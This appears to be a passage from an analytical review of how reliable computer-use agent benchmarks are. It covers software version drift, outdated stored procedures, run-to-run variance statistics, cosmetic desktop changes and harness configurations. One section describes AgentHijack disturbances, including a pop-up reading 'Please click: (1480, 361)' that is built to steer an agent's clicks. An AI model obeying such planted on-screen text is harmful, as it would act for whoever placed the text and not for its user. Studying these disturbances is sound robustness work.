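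| AWM | 87 | 61 | 88 | 62 |
| ReasoningBank | 93 | 74 | 90 | 70 |
| SKILL.nb | 111 | 108 | 110 | 111 |

All three systems did better from scratch on both newer versions than on GitLab 15.7. El Hattami and colleagues suggest that newer GitLab pages label their elements more consistently for browser-control software and may resemble the pages in the model's training data. They did not test either idea.

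With the old procedures, AWM lost 26 tasks on each newer version, and ReasoningBank lost 19 on one and 20 on the other. The agents had saved these procedures while working on the same 180 tasks, but the logs showed that many of them depended on old element identifiers or old positions on the page.

Outdated advice may explain only part of the loss. An agent that started from scratch could save new procedures as it worked, but the researchers discarded anything that an agent with old procedures learned about the new version.

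*REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two in a phone experiment that tested a small model on nine Android apps after an update, with five tasks per app. The model succeeded less often with procedures recorded on the old version (37.6%) than with no stored procedures (47.7%). In 62.2% of executions, a step that the update had broken still acted on something on the screen, and the agent typically noticed three steps later. The researchers had picked updates that changed a screen along a recorded path, so an ordinary update would probably do less damage.

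*Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) tested models trained to judge for themselves whether advice from real earlier software versions still applied. Their average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 91% for recognising advice they should follow, but only 64% for advice they should ignore and 59% for advice that was partly right.

Two benchmark runs therefore test the same agent only if its stored procedures are also the same. An agent that has practised on one software version keeps the procedures it learned there, even if the laboratory resets the test machine perfectly.

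### One moved button

A small change to GitLab's interface, such as moving the link to a project's commit history (the list of changes to its code), can affect several parts of a test. In GitLab 15.7, users opened the history by clicking text such as "48 Commits" in the project summary. Version 16.11 has a History button in the toolbar above the files. In 18.9, the button is in a different place and has a fixed identifier in the page's code.

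Suppose a task starts on the history page and asks the agent to find a certain person's latest change and comment on it. A laboratory then upgrades GitLab from 15.7 to 16.11 and changes nothing else.

An agent that opens the wrong change may need to return to the history page. An agent that reads the screen can look for the History button, which is arguably clearer than the old link, but one that follows a stored procedure and clicks where the link used to be may hit something else and continue from the wrong page.

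If the setup script opens the history by clicking the old link, it may now leave the browser on the project overview. The agent then starts with extra work that agents on 15.7 did not have. A script that goes straight to the history page's web address avoids the problem if the address is the same in both versions.

A checker that looks up the comment in GitLab's database is unaffected by the moved button, but one that opens the history page through the old link to find the comment will mark correct work as failed.

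All three faults are recorded as a 0, but only the agent's own mistake is evidence about its ability. Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver, a script that is known to complete the task correctly. A solver run on the new version from the task's real starting state would fail if the checker could no longer find correct work. The solver would need a route that does not depend on the old link, or it could break for the same reason as the setup script. The laboratory would also have to compare the first screenshot with the intended one, because a good solver might succeed despite a bad start and leave the setup fault unnoticed.

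### Frozen machines and changing ones

Many researchers conclude that a benchmark must freeze its software. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on websites that change continually, and want the prompt to state the versions of the agent's tools. The GitLab results support this advice. AWM completed either 88 or 62 tasks on GitLab 18.9, depending on what it had saved earlier. An unreported upgrade would add another difference that nobody could separate from the agent's ability.

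Other researchers object to frozen test machines because the computers people use keep changing. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) argues that static benchmarks "lack robustness to environment drift", meaning software updates, network variation and unfamiliar programs.

Their alternative is a website where a user chooses a computer set-up and writes a task. Two anonymous agents attempt it, and the user votes for the better one. The platform has more than 600 starting set-ups. Its maintainers rewrite the files every month, and each session shuffles file names and folders. From 2,201 votes on 12 agents, the researchers estimate a strength β for each agent such that

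$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{\beta_A}}{e^{\beta_A}+e^{\beta_B}}$$

The resulting ranking differs from OSWorld's. CoAct-1, an agent that combines clicking with code, had reported 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, then a record. Here, users judged its work correct 41.8% of the time, and it ranked fifth. The tasks and judges also differed, so this result doesn't show that CoAct-1 copes badly with updates. Wang and colleagues found that the agents ranked differently on tasks that resembled OSWorld's than on tasks that did not, so the choice of tasks explains at least part of the difference in ranking.

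Computer Agent Arena also holds more fixed than the argument implies. Both agents in a comparison get the same machine image, software versions and setup, and they run at the same time so that a website cannot change between their runs. The platform records the image and the exact software packages for every vote. Each comparison is therefore fair even though conditions vary from one vote to the next.

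This method can't measure how much an update harms agents, because the formula depends only on the difference between two agents' strengths. If a new release made every agent much worse by the same amount, the ranking would not change. A frozen benchmark can detect a change in one agent's ability over time, but it doesn't show how the agent would perform on other versions of the software. Measuring how an agent copes with an update requires testing it on the same tasks before and after the update. Wang and colleagues describe their platform as a complement to benchmarks.

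### Several fixed versions

A benchmark can include several fixed versions of the same software. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) has six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, modelled on web design from different periods. The data and the 231 goals are the same across versions. Because the versions are reconstructions, they show how a redesign can affect agents but not how often real updates have such effects.

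The effect of the software version depended on how the agent saw the page. When Qwen-3 VL 8B received screenshots with numbered marks on the elements, its success rate, averaged over three runs, ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across the versions. When it received the page as text, the rate varied by only 7 or 8 points. Newer designs were not steadily easier. With marked screenshots, the model scored 21.4% on the fourth version and 14.2% on the fifth, a modern design whose shop has pop-up advertisements.

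Training on one version made agents less adaptable. After training on the oldest design, the text model Qwen-3 4B scored 23.0% on that design, but its score on the fifth design fell from 18.8% to 9.7%. A benchmark that used only the oldest design would have shown a small improvement.

A desktop benchmark could do the same with real releases. It would name one as the reference version for comparisons over time, and publish the scores on the others beside it. Suppose two agents got these results:

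| Agent | Reference release | Older release | Newer release | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 59% | 2 points |
| B | 66% | 51% | 48% | 18 points |

B is better for a company that controls its software versions, while A is safer for one that installs updates as they arrive. An average would favour A without showing why. The maintainers could also keep one release private to prevent developers from training on every version in the test.

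Each version needs its own machine image, and someone has to confirm that every setup script and checker works on it. Each version also has to be paid for as a separate run. At about \$36 a task, running OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks once with Claude Opus 4.7 costs roughly \$3,900, so four versions would cost about \$15,600. Running only a sample of the tasks on the extra versions would be cheaper, but a small sample makes it harder to distinguish the effect of a release from chance.

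## Repeated OSWorld runs: chance and cosmetic desktop differences

Before a laboratory blames a lower score on an update or a faulty reset, it has to know how much scores vary between runs under the same conditions. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* by giving agents the same 361 OSWorld tasks several times. They also changed the desktop's appearance to test whether that made the agents less reliable.

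GPT-5, running in the Agent S3 harness, completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. It completed the 42% in between, roughly 150 tasks, in some runs but not others. Its average over three runs was 57.6%, but an agent that solved the same 58% of tasks every time would have about the same average.

### Pass^k and the paired tests

Suppose an agent attempts each of *N* tasks *n* times and succeeds $c_x$ times on task *x*. Then

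$$\text{Pass}^k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction for each task is the share of possible selections of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. For *k* = 1, a task with two successes in three runs contributes 2/3. For *k* = 2, it contributes 1/3, because only one of the three possible pairs contains both successes. For *k* = 3, it contributes 0, because one run failed. Pass^1 is therefore the ordinary average success rate, and with three runs, Pass^3 is the share of tasks that the agent never failed.

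The measure gets stricter quickly as *k* grows. An agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing it ten times in a row. GPT-5 may therefore nearly always succeed on many of the tasks it did not complete in every run. For the same reason, a Pass^10 figure is not comparable with a Pass^3 figure.

An average can also stay the same while individual tasks change, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare two conditions task by task. They treat a task as reliably solved if every run succeeded. Let *G* be the number of tasks that became reliably solved in the new condition and *L* the number that ceased to be. McNemar's test uses

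$$\chi^2=\frac{(G-L)^2}{G+L}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 10 tasks became reliable and 30 stopped being reliable, the net loss is 20 and the value is 10, which is strong evidence of a real change. If 60 became reliable and 80 stopped being reliable, the net loss is still 20 but the value is only 2.9. With that much movement in both directions, chance could easily produce a net loss of 20.

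McNemar's test doesn't count a task's change from one success in three runs to two, so the researchers also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the tasks by how much their number of successes changed and checks whether the improvements outweigh the declines.

### Removing the model's randomness

Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at temperature 0 the model always outputs the most probable option. The output can still vary slightly with the server's other requests, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also used a method that prevents this variation. They tested three small models over three runs.

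| Model | Average and Pass^3, ordinary settings | Average and Pass^3, randomness removed | Net change in reliably solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9%, 22.2% | 29.3%, 16.6% | −20 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6%, 12.5% | 25.9%, 18.0% | +20 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3%, 15.2% | 29.0%, 20.5% | +19 |

OpenCUA and UI-TARS became more reliable and Qwen became less so. The setting changed the agents' average performance as well as how much they varied. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that some randomness helps an agent adapt to small differences in the environment, but they did not test this separately. They also had each model write a plan once and follow it in every run. Compared with ordinary settings, this made little difference to Qwen and brought the other two modest gains.

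If a model always gives the same output for the same input, its runs can differ only when the input differs. The average success rate was still 7.9 to 12.7 points above Pass^3, so the screenshots must have varied between runs, unless some other part of the harness did. Even after a perfect reset, screenshots can differ because a window opens half a second later, a web page has changed, or the clock in the corner of the screen shows a different time.

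The gap also shows roughly how many tasks had mixed results. Over three runs, a task with one success adds a third of a task to the gap, and a task with two adds two thirds, so the share of tasks with mixed results is between 1.5 and 3 times the gap. For OpenCUA, that is 12% to 24%.

### Clearer instructions

Clarifying the instructions raised Pass^3 for the three stronger models in the study. GPT-5 went from 45.4% to 57.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2% to 67.3%, and Kimi K2.5 from 35.7% to 38.2%. Kimi's net gain of nine reliably solved tasks was not significant, but its average number of successes per task rose significantly.

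GPT-5 wrote the clearer versions by reading each task's checker and adding any requirements missing from the instruction. People then corrected 25 of the 361 new instructions, because 20 made the task impossible and 5 made it trivial.

Part of the gain came from repairing the benchmark. In one task, a user asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the checker accepts only a document with exactly three pieces of text. Agents that listed five addresses failed every time until the new instruction asked for three, and then they passed every time. The agents had not improved at finding addresses. Their original failures came from the same kind of checker fault that the OSWorld audits found.

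Other instructions were ambiguous, as real requests often are. "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could apply to the open document or to every new one, and a "note" on a slide could be a comment or a speaker note. An agent that interprets the instruction differently on each run will get mixed results even if the machine never changes.

The researchers also let agents try again up to five times after a failure. Pass^3 rose to between 63% and 71% for the three models when a language model played the user and explained what was wrong, and was between 50% and 67% when the agents learned only that they had failed. These scores aren't comparable with ordinary ones, because an agent isn't normally told whether it passed. Some of the feedback also nearly gave away the answer, as in a task about screen dimming, where it named the exact system setting and the value the checker required.

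### Equal totals, different tasks

In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on short tasks with web interface components such as sliders and date pickers. They ran 278 of the tasks twice to see how stable the results were. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, scored 52.5% both times, but the outcome changed on 17.3% of the tasks.

That is 48 tasks, of which 24 went from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. The model passed 122 tasks (43.9%) in both runs and 170 (61.2%) in at least one. A developer who thought the two runs came from different versions of an agent could spend days trying to explain differences that came from chance.

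Guan and colleagues repeated the test with eight combinations of model and harness. Total scores moved by at most 1.4 points between runs, but 2.5% to 17.3% of tasks changed outcome. The median task in the full benchmark takes a person two steps, so these figures may understate the variation on longer desktop tasks, where an agent has more chances to take a different route.

An agent's score on a long task can vary widely between attempts. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 106 tasks in business web applications, with partial credit for each requirement met. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one task about a workplace grievance three times and scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679. On an expenses task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. Counting the best of three attempts instead of one raised the overall scores of the four models tested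 by roughly 8 points.

Shi and colleagues attribute this variation to the route an agent takes. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may have too few left to finish the task, so a small early difference can decide the result. They also argue that the environment cannot have caused the variation, because they reset it to an identical state before each run. This claim is too strong, since a reset does not control response times, and they mention delayed processing and outdated browser data as reasons an action may not take effect immediately.

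### How far a score moves by chance

Suppose an agent attempts 361 tasks. It always succeeds on 50% of them, never succeeds on 20%, and succeeds half the time on the other 30%. Its average score is 50% plus half of 30%, or 65%.

Only the last group, about 108 tasks, can change the score between runs. A task with success probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is a half and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the score is

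$$\frac{\sqrt{108.3\times0.25}}{361}=1.4\text{ percentage points}$$

The usual binomial formula gives a larger figure:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{361}}=2.5\text{ percentage points}$$

The binomial formula treats the 361 tasks as a random sample from a much larger collection. Another sample might contain more tasks that the agent always solves, or more that it never solves, and the 2.5 points include this variation. Rerunning the same benchmark removes it because the tasks stay the same.

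The smaller figure, 1.4 points, measures how much a laboratory's score would change if it ran the same agent on the same tasks again, so it is the one to use when checking whether a new machine image affected the results. Predicting how often the agent will succeed at similar office work requires the larger figure, 2.5 points, which indicates how well the score represents the agent's success on other tasks of the same kind. This assumes that the benchmark's designers chose tasks at random, which they did not.

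Averaging ten runs of the benchmark reduces the run-to-run standard deviation from 1.4 points to 0.5. The uncertainty about performance on other tasks falls only from 2.5 points to 2.1, because all ten runs use the same tasks.

When two agents each run the benchmark once, chance affects both scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so two equally good agents would differ by 4 points or more about one time in twenty. Readers of a leaderboard that lists single runs cannot tell such a difference from a real one.

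The example is simple but close to some real results. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one model on 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. For GPT-5 on OSWorld, 42% of tasks had mixed results, which could give a standard deviation of about 1.7 points if each of those tasks succeeded about half the time.

A laboratory can estimate the figure without knowing the true success rate of any task. If *F* of *N* tasks change outcome between two identical runs, the standard deviation of one run's score is approximately

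$$\frac{\sqrt{F/2}}{N}$$

For GPT-5 mini's 48 changes in 278 tasks, this gives 1.8 points, compared with 3.0 from the binomial formula. Guan and colleagues resampled tasks to get a 95% interval of 47.1% to 57.9% for the same model. That interval describes how much the score might differ on other tasks, so it is consistent with two runs having the same total.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes comparing the variation between runs with the maximum possible at the same average score. In the 361-task example, the average variance within a task is 0.075. The maximum is 0.2275, which would occur if every task had a 65% chance of success. The agent therefore has about a third of the possible variation. This ratio allows a fairer comparison between agents with different scores.

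These calculations assume that task results are independent. A website outage or an overloaded server can spoil many tasks in the same run, which makes the true variation larger than calculated. The calculations also don't cover differences between two laboratories' machines, because a wrong font or program version can shift every run in the same direction.

### Wallpaper, cursor, dock, icons and time zone

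Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues prepared two altered versions of OSWorld's desktop to test whether a desktop's appearance matters.

| Setting | Original desktop | First altered desktop | Second altered desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | Jammy Jellyfish | Jammy Jellyfish | Optical Fibers |
| Cursor size | 24 pixels | 48 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Dock position | Left | Bottom | Right |
| Icon theme | Yaru | Adwaita | Humanity |
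| Time zone | Los Angeles | Tokyo | London |

Each agent completed three runs on the original desktop. For comparison, the researchers combined the first of those runs with one run on each of the two altered desktops. A task counted as reliably solved across desktops if the agent succeeded in all three runs of this combined set.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's Pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557, a net loss of 20 reliably solved tasks. Both this loss and the fall in its average number of successes were significant. GPT-5's Pass^3 fell from 0.454 to 0.416 and Kimi K2.5's from 0.357 to 0.355, but neither change was significant. The GPT-5 figures are slightly inconsistent, since the reported net loss is 10 tasks but the fall in Pass^3 corresponds to about 14.

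Claude's average success rate over three runs fell 2.7 points, from 70.2% to 67.5%, when two of the runs were replaced with runs on altered desktops. Those two runs averaged about 4 points lower than the ones they replaced, a gap as large as many differences between competing agents.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that harmless changes to the environment reduce reliability, but their evidence supports this for one model out of three. With three models and a 5% threshold, there is about a 14% chance that at least one would show a significant change by chance alone. The other two models may still have been affected, particularly GPT-5. Kimi also had fewer tasks on which its reliability could drop, because it reliably solved only about 129 before the changes, compared with Claude's 221.

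### Is a time zone cosmetic?

The researchers describe all five changes as "purely cosmetic". That fits the wallpaper change better than the time zone change, which can also change the date. Los Angeles and Tokyo are 16 or 17 hours apart, so their dates differ about two thirds of the time. The dates in Los Angeles and London differ about a third of the time.

OSWorld's car-hire task asks for dates in "next month". On the evening of 31 May in Los Angeles, next month is June on a machine set to local time but July on one set to Tokyo time, where it is already 1 June. An agent that relies on the machine's clock will choose different dates on the two machines, and its work will pass only if the checker uses the same clock. A task about recent files, calendar entries or the time of an email could have the same problem. If a task asked the agent to switch the machine to London time, it would already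 be done on the second altered desktop.

A dock at the bottom of the screen leaves less height for windows, so a button near the lower edge may move or disappear from the screenshot. A setup script that clicks at a fixed position could then miss its target before the agent starts. A 48-pixel cursor could cover a small icon or a few letters if the screenshot includes the cursor.

Claude may therefore have lost some tasks because the task itself changed or the setup was faulty. Each altered desktop combined several changes, so readers cannot tell from the published totals which ones mattered. A follow-up could keep the time zone fixed and change the other settings one at a time. As with a software update, running an automatic solver and checking the starting state could rule out broken tasks and setups.

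### Moved windows in 2024

In 2024, OSWorld's designers ran an earlier experiment of this kind on 28 tasks where an agent using GPT-4V did comparatively well, with a success rate of 50.8%. Before each attempt, they moved the program's window, shrank it to its smallest size, or covered the screen with unrelated programs. Performance dropped by 60% to 80%. The agent could often switch to the right window but failed to maximise it.

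The drop is large, but choosing tasks that an agent did well on can exaggerate it. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the agent might have scored lower on a second attempt even with the windows in their usual places. GPT-4V was also a much weaker agent than those in the 2026 study, so its losses are a poor guide to how current models handle a small window.

### Pop-ups, new resolutions and lost connections

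*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes more disruptive changes. It applies nine disturbances to each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, which gives 3,321 disturbed tasks. Some disturbances alter what the agent sees, some interrupt it during the task, and some spoil the environment before the task starts. The table gives the results for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best existing agent in the test.

| Disturbance | Tasks completed | Change in percentage points |
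|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | – |
| Pop-up window | 10.3% | −13.9 |
| Request to log in | 10.5% | −13.7 |
| Different screen resolution | 11.7% | −12.5 |
| Overlapping programs | 19.3% | −5.0 |
| Program minimised during the task | 20.8% | −3.4 |
| Lost network connection | 22.0% | −2.2 |
| Accidental click during the task | 22.5% | −1.7 |
| Subtitles across the screen | 22.8% | −1.5 |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% | −0.9 |

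Sun and colleagues give an average of 18.7% for this agent, but that includes the undisturbed run. The nine disturbances alone average 18.1%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran the same model repeatedly, so their results help to judge these differences. Under ordinary settings, the results imply a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.7 points. If each figure in the table comes from a single run, chance alone could produce a difference of 3 to 5 points. The effects of pop-ups, login requests and resolution are clearly larger than that, but those of marks, subtitles, accidental clicks and a lost connection are not. The fact that all nine scores are lower does not show that every disturbance does harm, because they are all compared with the same undisturbed run, which may have scored high by chance.

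The changes with the largest effects differ in how closely they resemble configuration drift. An example pop-up in the paper contains the text "Please click: (1480, 361)", which is closer to a trick than to an ordinary notification. A login request can make a task impossible because the agent does not know the password, so a low score there may reflect the starting state more than the agent. Changing the resolution halved the agent's score, and this is the closest match to configuration drift because two laboratories could easily use different screen sizes.

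Sun and colleagues also built an agent with a helper that checks the starting state and asks for a new setup if something is wrong. It completed 20.2% of the tasks with login requests, almost twice as many as UI-TARS. Much of that gain may come from getting a repaired machine, which a benchmark could provide to every agent by checking its setup, as WindowsAgentArena-V2 does. The researchers also trained their agent on 128 tasks from the benchmark, which could have raised its scores further.

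The paper gives the step budget as 15 in one place and 10 in another. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which is correct, because closing a pop-up or reopening a minimised program uses up steps.

The effect of a visual change also depends on how an agent finds things on the screen. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), visual disturbances lowered scores by 6.6% to 12.5% for three agents that click at screen coordinates, and by 20.0% to 62.5% for three that choose from a set of identified elements. The agents differ in other ways too, so this does not prove that using coordinates reduces the loss. But because the losses vary so much, a laboratory cannot correct for an altered desktop by adding the same number of points to every agent's score.

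## One model under 126 harness configurations

Two laboratories with identical virtual machines can still give a model different screenshots, different records of its earlier actions and different rules for writing a click, because the harness sets all three. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these choices by running eight models on the same 55 OSWorld tasks and varying only the harness. The paper defines the "harness tax" as the drop in a model's performance when it moves from a harness that suits it to another one.

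### Five components

The action interface determines which actions a model can request and how it gives a position on the screen. In the study, a click 240 pixels from the left and 160 from the top of a full-size screenshot would look like this:

| Action interface | The click | How the model gives a position |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive API | `click(x=240, y=160)` | Two separate whole numbers, in pixels |
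| Unified-schema API | `computer_use(action='left_click', coordinate=[125, 148])` | A list of two numbers on a grid from 0 to 999 |
| Code-as-action | `pyautogui.click(240, 160)` | Pixels, inside a Python program that can contain loops |

The output format determines whether the model writes its request in its API's tool-call field, as a block of Python or as a block of JSON. The harness reads the Python block without running it, so any of the three formats can be used with any of the three interfaces.

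The other components control what the model sees. It can receive the full text of its earlier turns, the most recent turns with short notes on older ones, or only the notes. The full and recent histories can come with 1, 5 or 10 screenshots, while the notes come only with the current screenshot. This makes seven combinations. The harness sends each screenshot at 1920 by 1080 pixels or shrinks it to 1280 by 720. The desktop stays at the larger size, so a laboratory can follow OSWorld's screen setting exactly and still send the model smaller screenshots.

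$$3\text{ interfaces}\times3\text{ formats}\times7\text{ histories}\times2\text{ resolutions}=126$$

Every configuration allows the model 50 responses per task, and one response can contain several actions. The harness checks the whole response before carrying out any of it. If anything is invalid, the harness resends the same request without explaining the error. After three invalid responses, the attempt ends with a score of zero.

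### The same change helped one model and hurt another

With the primitive API, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 87.66 out of 100 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 28.90. When Zhao and colleagues switched to the unified-schema API and changed nothing else, Kimi K3 fell to 32.72 and Qwen rose to 81.64. A laboratory that tested only one API would have found either Kimi K3 ahead by 59 points or Qwen ahead by 49, depending on which it used.

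Across the 18 pairs of one-screenshot configurations that differed only in whether they used the primitive API, using it raised Kimi K3's score by an average of 38.52 points and lowered Qwen's by an average of 34.48.

The table gives each model's average and its range over all 126 configurations. The last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenth.

| Model | Average | Worst | Best | Middle 80% |
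|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.31 | 57.99 | 94.37 | 84.27–94.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.58 | 14.29 | 94.07 | 52.45–88.33 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 72.89 | 9.09 | 92.36 | 49.80–86.90 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 67.99 | 10.91 | 90.71 | 38.91–86.70 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 62.87 | 24.35 | 88.91 | 39.43–79.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.27 | 3.77 | 95.87 | 33.02–90.54 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24.62 | 1.82 | 81.62 | 3.64–70.54 |
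| Kimi K2.6 | 20.45 | 0.00 | 56.00 | 1.87–43.58 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 have almost the same best score, but their worst scores are 44 points apart. Kimi K3 has the highest single score in the study but only the sixth-highest average.

Training probably explains much of this. Alibaba Cloud's *GUI-Plus* documentation describes a single tool whose `action` argument takes values such as `left_click_drag` and `hscroll`. This closely resembles the unified-schema API that suited Qwen. Other developers have their own conventions. Google, for example, uses separate x and y values, as in the primitive API, but on a grid from 0 to 1000.

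Researchers sometimes choose a harness to match the format a model was trained on. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) runs most of its models in Agent S3, where the model describes its target in words and a second model finds the coordinates. OpenCUA was trained to output coordinates itself, so *GUI-HARVEST* runs it in its official harness.

### Three tries at one click

In one of the 55 tasks, the agent must insert an audio file, `Baseball.mp3`, into an Impress presentation. With the unified-schema API, Qwen3.8 Flash Next inserted the file, saved the presentation and scored 100 after 13 responses.

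With the primitive API, the same model output a click at `x=[780], y=[126]`. The square brackets make each value a list, but the API accepts only plain whole numbers. The harness rejected the response and retried the same request twice, and the model made the same kind of mistake each time. The attempt scored zero, and the mouse never moved.

The brackets look like a carryover from a format that gives positions as lists. A more lenient harness could have removed them, but the click might still have missed. If the model was also using the 0–999 grid, then 780 meant a point about 1,498 pixels from the left, roughly 700 pixels from where the repaired click would have landed.

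### Failed formatting or weaker computer use?

Qwen's full results on the 55 tasks show that formatting was only part of the problem:

| How the attempt ended | Unified-schema API | Primitive API |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated format errors | 2 | 20 |
| No responses left | 2 | 16 |
| Otherwise | 51 | 19 |
| Average score | 81.64 | 28.90 |

The twenty tasks that ended in a format error are worth 36.4 points. Even if Qwen would have completed all of them with the unified-schema API, at least 16 of the 52.7 points it lost must have come from other tasks. Excluding attempts that ended in a format error, Qwen averaged 84.7 with the unified-schema API and 45.4 with the primitive API.

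That remaining gap could come from misplaced clicks rather than a poorer understanding of the tasks, because a response can pass the format check and still click in the wrong place. The centre of the screen is about (500, 500) on the 0–999 grid. If a model gives those numbers to the primitive API, the harness treats them as pixels and clicks 460 pixels too far to the left. An agent that keeps missing would use up its 50 responses, which fits the rise from 2 to 16, although the counts alone can't confirm this explanation.

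For Kimi K3, formatting matters much more. Over all configurations, 34.38% of its attempts ended because it produced no valid response, more than half of them at the first decision, and only 1.27% ran out of responses. Every format failure scores zero, so its overall average of 58.27 implies an average of about 89 on the other attempts (58.27 / 0.6562), slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra's overall average. The comparison favors Kimi K3, because those attempts may have been on easier tasks or in better configurations, but the model can clearly operate a desktop when the harness accepts its output.

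DeepSeek v4.1 Flash ran out of responses in 19.80% of its attempts, and about a fifth of those still earned some credit. Publishing only the average score hides these differences, even though different failures need different fixes. For example, a developer can quickly repair a misplaced bracket, but a model that gets lost in Impress needs better training.

### Format, history, screenshots and resolution

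The action interface had the largest average effect for six of the eight models. The output format could also matter, and its effect depended on the interface. Switching Qwen3.8 Flash Next from native tool calls to Python blocks lowered its score by 2.10 points with the unified-schema API but raised it by 14.52 with the primitive API. For Kimi K3, changing the format alone moved the score up or down by an average of 21.24 points.

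When models could see only the current screenshot, replacing the full history with short notes lowered every model's average score. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash lost the most (24.47 points), GPT-6 Astra lost 11.45, and Qwen3.5 397B lost the least (6.66). The notes list the actions a model took, so they may leave out information it read on an earlier screen and needs later.

Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored higher with several screenshots than with one. Over three runs at each setting, it averaged 76.85 with one screenshot, 84.92 with three and about 82.5 with four, five or ten. The best number of screenshots changed from run to run, so the peak at three may be chance. Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing some of the five latest screenshots with older ones, which raised the average from 82.63 to 83.17 or 85.37, depending on which they kept. They conclude that mixing old and new screenshots works better,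 but the evidence is weak because each setting had only three runs, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 3.6 points.

Shrinking the screenshots helped Qwen3.8 Flash Next and harmed DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. Qwen3.8 27B, which Zhao and colleagues used in a separate training experiment, averaged 71.87 with small images and 54.39 with large ones. A laboratory that sends larger images to give every model more detail could therefore put some models at a disadvantage.

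### The Harness Index

Zhao and colleagues propose a single figure that rewards a high average and penalises variation between harnesses. If a model scores $s_h$ on a task under harness *h*, and there are *H* harnesses, the Harness Index for that task is

$$\text{HI}=100-\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(100-s_h)^2}$$

Each term is the square of the distance from a perfect score, so one large shortfall counts for more than several small ones. Suppose there are two harnesses, and two models that both average 80 on a task:

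- Model A scores 80 under both. Its shortfalls are 20 and 20, and its index is 100 − √400 = 80.
- Model B scores 100 and 60. Its shortfalls are 0 and 40, and its index is 100 − √800 = 71.7.

The final index is calculated for each task and then averaged over all tasks, so it includes changes that cancel out in the total score. For example, a model that passes only the first of two tasks under one harness, and only the second under the other, scores 50% in total under both. Its index is 29.3, because each task scores 100 under one harness and 0 under the other.

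When each task gets only one attempt per configuration, the index mixes sensitivity to the harness with ordinary variation between runs. An agent that passes a task half the time by luck, whatever the harness, also gets about 29.3. The index ranks all eight models in the same order as their plain averages, with GPT-6 Astra first at 73.62 and Kimi K2.6 last at 12.31. The spread from worst to best is easier to interpret than the index.

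### Error messages and further training

The simplest remedy Zhao and colleagues tested for invalid responses was to send the rejected output back to the model with a message describing the error. They reran Qwen3.8 Flash Next this way in all 126 configurations. In 98.70% of cases where the first response was invalid, the model produced a valid one within its three tries.

On the audio task, Qwen first put both coordinates into `x` and left out `y`. It corrected this after one error message and scored 100. However, it needed 41 responses, compared with 13 under the unified-schema API, so the message helped Qwen fix the mistake but did not make the interface as easy to use. Of all attempts with at least one corrected error, 54.27% earned full credit and 37.93% earned none.

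Scores were also 1.46, 2.60 and 4.40 points higher with messages in three configurations that Zhao and colleagues tested both ways. All three used the unified-schema API, which Qwen already handled well. The gain could be much larger with the primitive API, where format errors ended 20 of 55 attempts.

As the other remedy, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 27B further on about 300,000 single steps from other tasks. A tenth of the steps came from all 126 configurations and the rest from one harness. The average score rose from 63.19 to 68.30, with gains in 95 configurations. They suggest that a small amount of varied data can make a model much more adaptable, but the extra practice alone could explain the gain. To rule that out, they would also have needed to train a copy on the same amount of data from the single harness. The model also remained uneven, scoring 25.3 points higher with the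 unified-schema API than with the primitive API before training and 23.3 points higher afterwards.

### How far the results reach

With 55 tasks, each task is worth 1.8 points, and most results come from a single attempt per task and configuration. Three identical runs of Qwen3.8 Flash Next with one screenshot scored between 70.47 and 83.02. Random variation of that size can't explain a reversal of more than 50 points, but it does affect the extremes, because the best and worst of 126 single runs are partly due to luck.

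The retry rule makes the harness tax look larger than it would be in practice. Few developers would build a product that rejected a click three times without telling the model why, and the experiment with error messages shows how often a model can recover.

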